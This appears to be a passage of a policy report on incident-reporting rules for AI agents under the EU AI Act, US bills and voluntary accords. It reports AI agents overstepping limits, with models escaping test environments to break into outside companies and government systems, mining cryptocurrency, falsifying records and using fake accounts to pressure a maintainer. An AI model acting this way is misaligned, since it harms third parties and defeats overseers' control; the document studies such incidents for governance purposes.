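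The Commission's approach also has a geographical limit. It would be hard to show that the Medicare breach in Australia affected the EU market. The AI Office might still want to know about it, because the same model could do the same thing in Europe.

### What OpenAI reported and what it left out

OpenAI's choices are the best available evidence of how a company applies the duty. By 18 September 2026, it had reported the Hugging Face incident but had not reported its agents' use of the German-language wiki or filed a formal report on the RubyGems incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incidents" rather narrowly.

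The wiki incident is the easier omission to defend. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) places it below the Act's threshold, and thousands of unwanted posts on a nearly abandoned website are hard to describe as serious harm to property.

The RubyGems case is harder to judge. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws. If OpenAI's account is right, the incident may not have been serious in the legal sense. But it looks reportable under the Commission's guidelines, because the attack led RubyGems to close registration for four days and the researchers who traced it found attempts to steal users' access keys.

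The spokesperson spoke only a week after the researchers published their findings. If OpenAI first learned of its agents' role from those findings, it had by then missed the Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches but not the 15-day deadline for harm to property. If it had known since the spring, it had missed both deadlines.

OpenAI had also publicly announced the one incident it reported. The filing may have given the AI Office more detail, but it is weak evidence that the duty reveals incidents that would otherwise stay hidden.

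### The AI Office's first enforcement steps

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. The Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models. These channels could give it information that a developer chose not to report.

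The August requests were a general check on developers. In October the Commission followed with questions about the agent attacks, demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the AI Office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

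*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was also asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission should not have needed to ask for the number of incidents if the reporting duty had worked as intended.

News reports differ on whether this amounts to an investigation. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as investigating both companies in October, and Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that the AI Office had opened an investigation. However, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg in early December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. According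 to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January. The Commission's statement is the better evidence because the Commission would open any formal investigation, and none had begun by 6 December 2026.

If the Commission goes ahead, it could fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. It may not need to prove that the company failed to report an incident. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That would avoid the argument over Article 3(49) but not the one over testing. Timing could also be a problem, because the Hugging Face and RubyGems attacks took place before the AI Office could impose fines. The Commission might answer that a company that still has not reported an incident is continuing to break the law.

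Advisers and campaigners think the AI Office depends too much on what companies tell it. Independent experts on the Act's Scientific Panel warned Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported, according to Euronews. In an open letter, which Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups ask EU leaders to build the EU's own capacity to check developers' claims, including claims about their use of compute.

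### The three invented cases

Article 73 would not require a report in any of the three cases. The agents are doing general computing work, not one of the high-risk tasks, and a $2,400 loss is not serious harm on any ordinary reading. Even if a recruitment agent ran the same job in 2028, when the high-risk rules apply, its provider would have no serious incident to report. Its deployer would have to notify the provider if the job gave the deployer reason to think the system posed a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, but a job that harmed nobody probably would not give it such a reason.

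Article 55 leaves more room for argument if the agent runs on a model with systemic risk, but Case A still falls outside it. The agent used a valid key its deployer had given it, so nobody's security failed, and the only loss was a modest bill.

Case B is the closest to being reportable. An agent that found a key and used it on another company's machines has gained unauthorised access, which the Commission could treat as a cybersecurity breach. The developer would then have to report it, and a signatory of the Code would have five days to do so. The Act places this duty on a company that can examine the model, whereas the cybersecurity laws mostly rely on the owner of the machines. But the breach has to be serious, and neither the Act nor the Code sets a minimum level of seriousness. If no data leaked and nothing was damaged, a developer could reasonably decide not to report it.

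The developer in case B would also have to know about the job. Article 55 does not require the deployer to tell the developer, and Article 26(5) applies only to high-risk systems. Even if the developer reported the job to the AI Office, the owner of the machines might not find out.

Case C depends first on whether the Act applies. If the agent ran the job while the model was still in training, the research exemption probably covers it, since nothing left the developer's cluster. If the agent was doing ordinary work for staff, the Act's application is less clear. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover models a company never releases. But the Act's preamble excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An agent that tidies the company's files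 probably falls under this exclusion, but one that writes code for a commercial product may not.

Even if the Act applies, lost machine time on the developer's own cluster is not one of the four harms. The job could still be evidence in the developer's assessment of loss-of-control risk, which the Code also requires. A job the agent disguised should count for more in that assessment than one it simply ran. The developer would make that judgement itself, much as it would in California's quarterly summaries.

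### Explanations and transparency notices

Two other parts of the Act require disclosure, but neither covers an agent's hidden use of compute. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, and Article 50 requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI.

Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about them based on the output of a system on the high-risk list, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A rejected job applicant could use this right to ask what part an AI system played. The owner of the machines in case B could not, because running a job on a server is not a decision about a person. The gym customer whom an AI assistant removed from a waiting list could not use it either, because booking classes is not a high-risk purpose. Even when the right applies, the explanation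 covers the system's role in the decision, not what else the system did or what it cost.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies must make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, and must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. Developers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add these marks. Further rules cover deepfakes and systems that recognise emotions. An agent that emails a supplier may therefore have to identify itself as AI, but when the agent starts 16 processors, it deals only with other software, so there is no person to notify.

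If the marking rule had applied to OpenAI's internal tests, it might have helped the German wiki's moderator recognise the posts as machine-made, but it would not have shown whose agents were writing them. Logs could help to show that. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to keep logs and Article 26 requires deployers to retain them, but the EU has postponed both duties.

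## The view that the behaviour itself should be reported: bills in the US Congress

Bills before the US Congress would require developers to report some model behaviour even if it harms nobody. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in June, goes furthest. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, is closer to California's SB 53 but drops some of that law's harm requirements. Neither bill mentions an agent's unrequested use of compute, and neither appears to have become law by early December 2026.

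### A warning even when nothing breaks

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an episode that illustrates the argument for reporting before harm. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Between May and August 2026 it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. A rule that required reports only after harm would therefore not have covered the episode, even though the model had left its test and acted on a live government website.

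Moran called his bill an early-warning mechanism for dangerous or unexpected behaviour, according to a Reuters report relayed by PYMNTS. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, a release from his office, quotes him as saying the bill would give the government "the information needed to act quickly" when something goes wrong. It also quotes two advocacy groups that support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wants leaders to be able to respond "before incidents become bigger threats", and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network wants the government to have "a reliable window" into models with dangerous abilities.

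The sponsors reason that the damage from an overstep depends largely on what the agent reaches. A model that strays from a practice form to a real one does little harm if the real form is a visa application, but could do a great deal if it is a payment order or a hospital prescription. If the same weakness leads to both, learning about it from the visa application does much less harm. The sponsors assume this shared cause but offer no evidence for it in their statements.

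### How the AI Incident Reporting Act would work

The bill would have the Secretary of Commerce decide which models are covered, instead of defining them by compute. The Secretary would have 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds" and designate the models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The Secretary would have to give particular weight to whether a model can do the things the bill makes reportable. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model would also be covered if its changes bring the model over a threshold. This approach could include capable models that took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which SB 53 leaves out. The bill is less clear about when a new model would be covered. If Commerce designates models by name, an unreleased model could escape the rule during the months when only its developer is using it.

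A developer would have to report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that reportable activity had occurred. The Commerce Department could shorten that period and would have to require faster reports when there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

A duty to report the behaviour itself could have begun well before the Hugging Face attack. One team at OpenAI saw forbidden internet access in late May. If the team's knowledge had counted as the company's, a report would have been due by early June, more than a month before the break-in. If the reporting period had started only when staff linked their agents to the attack, on 20 July, the report would have been due by 27 July, six days after OpenAI told the public.

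#### What a developer would report

The bill lists seven kinds of reportable activity:

- behaviour expressing that the model is trying to escape human oversight, get around safeguards, deceive the people who test or operate it, avoid being shut down or changed, obtain "unauthorized access to tools, systems, or privileges", or weaken people's control over it in some other way;
- unauthorised access to model weights, theft of them, an attempted theft with a credible prospect of success, or signs that the model is trying to copy its weights out;
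- capabilities that could materially help cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure, at a level that could pose serious risks;
- evidence that the model, unprompted, can materially speed up or automate AI research, if the developer believes this could have serious implications for national security or public safety;
- capabilities that could materially help people obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
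- certain near misses;
- anything else that Commerce adds by regulation, if it relates to serious harm to national security or public safety.

The first item, the relevant one for agents, sets no minimum loss and does not require the attempt to succeed, so an agent's failed attempt to use a stolen password is reportable.

The same item exempts behaviour that arose solely through an evaluation designed to elicit it, provided that the model was not in production deployment and the behaviour does not indicate that the model would act similarly in deployment. OpenAI could hardly have relied on this exception for the attack on Hugging Face, because its test was meant to measure hacking skill against set targets and did not call for breaking into another company.

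Google would have a better argument about the Gemini incident. The hacking exercise was designed to elicit break-ins, and Google believes the model mistook the three companies' websites for part of it. The exception depends on the test's purpose, whether or not its effects reached outsiders. Google would also have to show that the behaviour is not evidence of how the model would act in deployment, but Google would be the first to judge this and might never have to defend its judgement.

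The near-miss clause covers only events of the first five kinds that were reasonably likely to happen and would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety. Something unrelated to the developer's own safeguards must have prevented the event, such as a third party's action, a user's lack of skill or luck, so a developer whose safeguards worked would have nothing to report under this clause. The clause adds little for misconduct by an agent, because the first item already covers attempts. Read literally, the first item includes attempts that the developer's safeguards stopped, but a developer could cite the near-miss clause to argue that Congress did not want those reported.

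#### What happens to a report

The report would describe the incident, when the developer discovered it, any known cause or failed safeguard, and any implications for security or safety. Developers could file before they had all the facts and would then have to send updates.

The Commerce Department would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving a report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days of receiving a supplemental report. Read literally, the bill sets no deadline for passing on other initial reports. Moran's office says the 48-hour deadline would also apply to evidence that a model can improve itself, but the bill's text applies it only if the risk is imminent or ongoing.

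The bill would not require anyone to tell the owner of the affected machines. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, so if the model involved had been a designated one, a report would have been due by 19 August, 22 days before the company emailed Services Australia. The report would have gone to the US government, which would have had no duty to pass it on to Australia.

#### Protection for the company that reports

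A candid report can set out what failed and when the company knew, and Hoefer points out that this information is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. To address this, Moran's bill would bar anyone from using a report as evidence, or obtaining it through discovery, in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer that filed it. The same would apply to material created solely to prepare the report. Federal, state and local governments could not use the information to regulate that developer or bring an enforcement action against it. Reports would be exempt from public records laws, and filing one would not waive trade-secret protection or legal privilege.

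A developer would remain liable for the incident itself if someone could prove the case with information obtained independently of the report. Agencies could also use a report to respond to a risk, and Commerce could use it to enforce the reporting duty.

Much would depend on how courts read these limits. Engineers usually investigate an incident to fix it, so their analysis would not have been created for the "sole purpose" of reporting, and a company might keep a second set of documents, written only for the report, so that those are protected. The bill also does not address evidence that investigators find only because of a report. The protection covers only the developer. If a developer reported the job in case B, the owner of the machines could not use the report to sue the developer, but the bill does not clearly prevent its use against the deployer.

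The Commerce Department could demand records, summon witnesses and order a developer to provide information it had left out. The maximum penalty would be $2 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. If a late report is a continuing violation, a developer that reported three weeks late could be fined up to $42 million. California's limit is $1 million per violation.

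### Misusing an account the agent may use

The bill names tools, systems and privileges, but not compute. This omission makes a large difference when the agent already has access to the machines, but little when they belong to a stranger, because a stranger's server is a "system" that the agent had no right to enter.

Suppose a company gives an agent a cloud account to test its software every night, and one night the agent uses the account to run a $2,400 simulation that nobody requested. The bill covers attempts to obtain unauthorised access, but this agent already had access to the account and used only the tools and privileges it had been given. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court made a similar distinction in federal hacking law between gaining unauthorised access and misusing access already granted.

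The rest of the first item could still apply. An agent that labelled the simulation as a routine test would have tried to deceive its operator, which is reportable whatever the job cost. But an agent that only left the job out of its summary would not clearly have attempted to evade oversight, particularly if the job appeared in a log the company could read. The developer might also argue that the company has not lost its ability to control the agent if it can cancel the account at any time.

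Wording like Moran's could produce an odd result for ROME, the model that mined cryptocurrency during its training. Its apparent probing of the internal network and the remote-access channel it opened would probably be reportable, but it is less certain that the mining would be, even though the mining was the part that used compute. The visa applications are also a difficult case, because the form was on a public website and it is doubtful that the model gained unauthorised access to anything.

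The Commerce Department could use the bill's last item to add misuse of compute, but only misuse related to serious harm, so a single inexpensive job would not be included.

Guidance that three federal agencies published in October 2026 comes closer to covering it. According to Hoefer, an agent causes a "control incident" under this guidance when it does something significant without being told to and so undermines its operator's policies or safeguards. The definition does not require any effect outside the developer, and breaking a written policy on what an account is for could meet it. However, the guidance is voluntary, and someone would still have to decide whether $2,400 was "significant".

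### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill. The bill borrows California's term "critical safety incident" and the same four events, but drops the requirement of death or bodily injury for two of them. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and loss of control of the model would be reportable even if nobody was hurt. Deception of the developer would still be reportable only if it demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, and the catastrophe clause would still require harm.

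| | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that Commerce designates | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Ordinary deadline | 7 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline starts | When the developer knows or reasonably believes | When it has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Urgent cases | Faster, on terms that Commerce sets | 24 hours, to a law enforcement agency |
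| Use of a report against the developer | Mostly barred | Not barred |
| Maximum penalty | $2 million per day | $1 million per day |

The bill does not define "loss of control". On a broad reading, a model that gets out of its test environment has escaped its developer's control, and OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack by 23 July. On a narrow reading, a developer loses control only when it can no longer stop the model. Other parts of the bill offer some support for including tests and internal work. The reporting form includes a question about whether an incident was associated with internal use, and while the clause on state law refers to loss of control over "a deployed model", the reporting trigger is not limited to deployed models. But neither point settles how far a model must stray before its developer has lost control.

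A regulator might not be able to settle a dispute about loss of control either. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the Under Secretary's power to make rules as "narrow", and the rules it lists concern safety frameworks, outside assessors, changes to models and coverage thresholds. A company that disagreed with the Under Secretary about loss of control could expect a court to decide.

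The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to train equally capable models with less compute. Moran's approach would work better in that case, but it would leave companies unsure of their position until Commerce had acted.

A FRONTIER report would need only the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, unless regulations required more. The bill gives the Under Secretary no power to summon witnesses or demand records about an incident. After an incident, the Under Secretary could order an assessment by a licensed outside organisation if the developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. State attorneys general could choose to receive the incident reports and could sue for penalties. The bill does not bar the use of a report against the company that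 filed it, so the company's lawyers would have good reason to read "loss of control" narrowly.

### The three invented cases

Both bills place the duty on developers, so neither requires anything of the deployer in case A or B. The table's entries are for an agent that runs on a covered model whose developer knows about the $2,400 job.

| | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
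| Case A (the deployer's cloud account) | Only if the agent disguised the job | Probably not |
| Case B (another company's machines) | Yes | Only if it counts as loss of control |
| Case C (the developer's own cluster) | Only if the agent got past a limit or disguised the job | Only if it counts as loss of control or as sufficiently dangerous deception |

In case A, Moran's bill covers more than California's law because deceiving an "operator" is enough. The bill does not define "operator", but the term would naturally include the deployer that gave the agent its task. The FRONTIER Act counts only deception of the developer.

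The bills differ most on Case B. The agent entered a system it had no right to use, with a key nobody had given it, which fits the wording of Moran's bill regardless of how much the computing cost. Of the rules examined so far, Moran's bill would be the first to clearly require a report on this case. However, the report would go to the Commerce Department, and the owner might still never learn who had used its machines. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could argue that a single job that ended by itself was a lapse in the agent's conduct, not a loss of control.

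In case C, Moran's exception for tests would not cover a job that the agent ran during training, because training is not an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. It would also not cover a job that the agent ran while working for staff. But if the agent had permission to start jobs on the cluster and did not hide this one, no part of the first item clearly applies. The FRONTIER Act raises the same dispute as California's deception clause, though a job that broke out of a sandbox might also count as loss of control.

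### Other bills in Congress

Moran also sponsors the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), with the California Democrat Ted Lieu. The bill would mainly give the Department of Homeland Security power to order a model slowed or shut down. It would cover companies with at least $500 million in yearly AI revenue and, in general, models developed with at least $100 million worth of computing, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Those companies would have to report certain safety incidents and preserve the records investigators need, CFO Dive reports. The duty to preserve records could matter in a case like Hugging Face, where OpenAI unknowingly wiped evidence.

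Politico lists both behaviour and harm among the events that could lead to a shutdown: an AI's efforts to conceal its capabilities or evade a shutdown order, loss of control, and conduct that leads to at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would write the rules on which companies, models and incidents the bill covers, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The agency would therefore decide whether a hidden job had to be reported. Failing to obey a shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day.

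In the Senate, Democrats Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republicans Katie Britt and James Lankford announced a transparency bill on 24 September. It would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026). A letter the same four senators wrote in December 2025 suggests what they mean by disclosure. In passages quoted by Sen. Britt's office, they compare model cards, the documents developers publish about their models, to nutrition labels, and call on companies to disclose new developments that affect security and user safety. Such disclosure would inform customers about how a model tends to behave, but it would be a poor way to notify a company that someone's agent had used its servers on a particular occasion.

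Other proposals in Congress are further from requiring incident reports. H.R. 9333 would set up a voluntary programme for reporting flaws in AI, according to *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, from House Science Committee Republicans. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to give the Department of Energy information before deploying a model, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Sen. Hawley's office.

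### Status and effect on state law

| Bill | Last recorded step | Would it override state reporting laws? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee since June; two Democrats joined as cosponsors in August | No |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Pending in the same committee in September | Yes, for developers |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Introduced on 23 July | No override reported |
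| Coons, Britt, Schatz and Lankford bill | Announced on 24 September | Unclear |

The committee stages come from LegiScan's *US HB9925* and *Bill Texts* (2026), and the cosponsors from PolicyRisk's *HR9477*. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

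Moran's bill would leave state reporting duties in place, so a frontier developer might have to report the same incident to the Commerce Department and to California, New York and Illinois. But the bill's limits on how reports can be used would bind the states. California's Attorney General, for example, could not build a case on a developer's report to the department and would need other evidence.

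The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause targets. The clause would also block the reporting duties in California's AB 1 if that bill passed. A state might argue that a duty already in force is not "new", but the sponsors plainly intend to cover existing duties, and the ban on enforcing such requirements, not just adopting them, supports that reading.

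States could still apply general laws that do not single out AI developers, and regulate deployers and users, provided they placed no substantive obligations on developers for building or releasing models. A state could therefore require the deployer in case B to tell the owner of the machines what its agent had done. Neither federal bill addresses notice to the owner.

The bill would give the Under Secretary 180 days to set up the system for receiving reports, but it does not delay its override of state laws. If the override took effect at once, developers could stop reporting to California months before they could report to the federal government. The override also has no end date. Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

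A broader Senate bill might also override state AI laws. Majority leader John Thune was negotiating it with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar in September, but no text was public by mid-month (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

### Burden, vague terms and premature rules

The industry's main complaint is the burden of several overlapping rules. Companies have asked for one federal guideline in place of several state ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors offer this, and Obernolte promises developers "clear rules of the road" in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. Replacing the state rules would not make incident reporting much less burdensome, because the federal triggers cover events that the three states leave out.

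Moran's office answers the same objection by pointing out that Commerce would consult developers on the thresholds and avoid unnecessary burden. Under his bill, Commerce would also have to minimise duplication and undue reporting, and developers could file a short first report. These provisions would reduce the work of filing each report more than the number of reports. Commerce could choose which models to cover and could add kinds of reportable activity, but the bill gives it no clear power to remove one. If a developer's safeguards blocked a hundred attempts a day by agents to open forbidden files, the developer might have to report every attempt.

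Vagueness seems the more serious problem. To apply the phrase "behavior expressing that the model is attempting" to do something, a developer must infer a purpose from what software did, and companies and outsiders can disagree about purpose in good faith, as Google's explanation of the Gemini incident showed. For the items on dangerous capabilities, it is hard to know when the seven days begin, because a capability, unlike a break-in, has no obvious date. Moran's bill requires Commerce to issue guidelines within 180 days and to describe clearly what developers must report. That is a reasonable solution if the guidelines are good and on time, but the EU's late guidance on its own reporting duty gives some reason to doubt that they will be. The FRONTIER Act does less to address the problem, since it neither defines its broadest term nor assigns anyone to define it.

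Critics can also say that Congress would be writing rules before anyone knows which behaviour matters. Beall replies that Moran's bill would inform the government "without dictating how companies innovate". According to his office, Rep. Lieu told CNBC that Congress should pass the Kill Switch Act in 2026 because advanced models were already hacking other companies without authorisation.

The objection is weaker against a reporting duty than against a power to shut models down, because a government would use reports to find out which behaviour matters. It is stronger against the FRONTIER Act's override of state law. If Congress has chosen the wrong triggers, states could no longer try different ones for developers, and only another act of Congress could correct the mistake.

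## The view that companies should disclose voluntarily

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with leaders of six AI companies and told reporters that such firms should police themselves, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On this view, companies should decide what to disclose about their agents, when and to whom. The companies are somewhat more open to legal requirements. The accord states that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Anthropic supported California's SB 53, and OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen it. The practical disagreement is therefore about how much governments can leave to companies in the meantime.

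### The case for leaving it to companies

A voluntary commitment can take effect the day a company makes it, while reporting laws often take years to come into force. Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, but critical infrastructure companies are still not required to report under it. The EU's reporting duty for high-risk systems will not, in practice, apply to anyone before December 2027. The six companies in the accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, about three months after signing.

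Companies can also revise a promise quickly when their systems change. The accord commits them to ensuring that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Mascellino links this wording to the incidents disclosed in the preceding months. California's legislators, by contrast, cannot take up a bill responding to the same incidents until January 2027.

The best-supported argument is that companies volunteer details they would withhold if they faced a penalty. California's form asks for four items, one of them a short description. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI published a technical report and gave outside researchers access to its transcripts, which allowed them to report publicly that some agents had falsified records. A company that expected a fine, or a lawsuit based on its own filing, would have had good reason to disclose only the four items. But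 Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, so OpenAI's conduct shows less about what a company does when nobody outside knows of an incident.

Voluntary notice can also reach people whom the laws leave out. None of the AI laws and bills described so far requires anyone to tell the owner of the affected machines, but OpenAI told Hugging Face and Services Australia. Its email to the Australian agency, which Information Age quotes, was useful. It explained that the model had used a public page to run instructions on the server without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached personal information, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. However, the email was poorly timed and sent to a poorly chosen inbox.

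### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is two pages long. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four layers of controls that each company must put in place:

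- controls that monitor the abilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, and that keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors.

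None of the four layers requires a company to report an incident to a government, a customer or the owner of an affected machine. The reports go to the company's own directors, so a company could keep every commitment in the accord without telling anyone outside about a break-in. The controls could still help with disclosure, because a company has to notice a hidden job before it can report it.

The original text had no dates, but in December the companies agreed to those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company must form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The companies have not agreed when the auditors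 must finish their work, and the pledges remain voluntary.

The administration has asked for faster notice, though not through the accord. In October the leaders of its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force's first case was the Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and a vice chair of the task force, is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and other issues.

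This system could become the most important voluntary channel in the United States, but much about it is unsettled. It has no deadline, so it is hard to say when a notification is "delayed". The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October. That meeting started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, and one of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability" (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

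### OpenAI's statements after the wiki and Medicare incidents

OpenAI confirmed on 5 September 2026 that its agents had used the German wiki, a day after outside researchers described the posts. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI admits to 'wiki incident'* quotes the company as saying that it was "past time" to set standards for disclosing incidents of misalignment. OpenAI added that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment that appears in training, evaluation or deployment. When asked why it had waited for a news report before discussing the incident, the company did not immediately answer, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

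OpenAI was candid in the statement about having no standard, but its actions that week are better evidence of how voluntary disclosure works. Its security team had recorded the Medicare breach at least 24 days before the statement, but the company did not email Services Australia until five days after it. OpenAI had not disclosed the RubyGems attack either.

When OpenAI apologised to Australia on 28 September, it promised to work with the country on "practical approaches" to how developers and governments identify, disclose and respond to what AI systems do on other people's networks, whether malicious or unintentional. It also named four government agencies whose systems its models had accessed and set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised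 to a parliamentary committee and described new internal measures for dealing with rogue agents (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

OpenAI's undertaking to Australia covers unintentional behaviour, so the company could not exclude an incident merely because it was unintended. But the undertaking commits OpenAI only to working out an approach with Australia. Until they agree on one, OpenAI still decides which incidents to disclose and how soon.

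### What Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed

Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Mascellino. Fischer and Presta call the company's report on its incidents comprehensive. In October 2026 Anthropic also published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, about a test in which a Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty". A company's lawyers would probably have cut that phrase from a filing that could lead to a penalty. However, the UK AI Security Institute had run the test and published its own findings, so Anthropic could not have kept the incident secret.

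Meta was the third large developer to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during testing. According to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the model, Muse Spark 1.1, got internet access by mistake during a hacking test and exploited a flaw in an unnamed outside company's service. Google disclosed the Gemini break-ins only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta.

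A voluntary system can put the more open companies at a disadvantage. Until the Journal's article appeared, Anthropic looked worse than Google partly because it had disclosed more. If customers and journalists judge companies by the number of incidents they admit, each company has a reason to wait for its rivals to go first. A joint commitment to disclose would reduce this problem, but the accord does not contain one.

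#### Sharing between developers

The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices. They did not agree to tell one another about incidents, though they could use the meetings to do so.

The Meta and Google incidents suggest why this would be useful. In both cases the testing firm Irregular set up the exercise incorrectly, and a model reached real companies as a result. Meta's case became public in early August, but outsiders could not connect it with Google's until September. A developer that had heard about the first mistake could have checked its own tests with Irregular for the same one. Irregular knew about both incidents and may have warned its other clients privately, so it is unclear how much a formal exchange would have added.

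### Deadlines, recipients and thresholds

The table below sets out what the main promises specify. It includes the EU's Code of Practice because companies choose whether to sign it.

| Promise | Deadline for reporting an incident | Recipient | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | None | A committee of the company's own board | "Issues", with no minimum |
| Planned US reporting system | Not yet public | The US government | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues |
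| OpenAI's statement on the wiki | None | Not named | Misalignment incidents, under standards still to be written |
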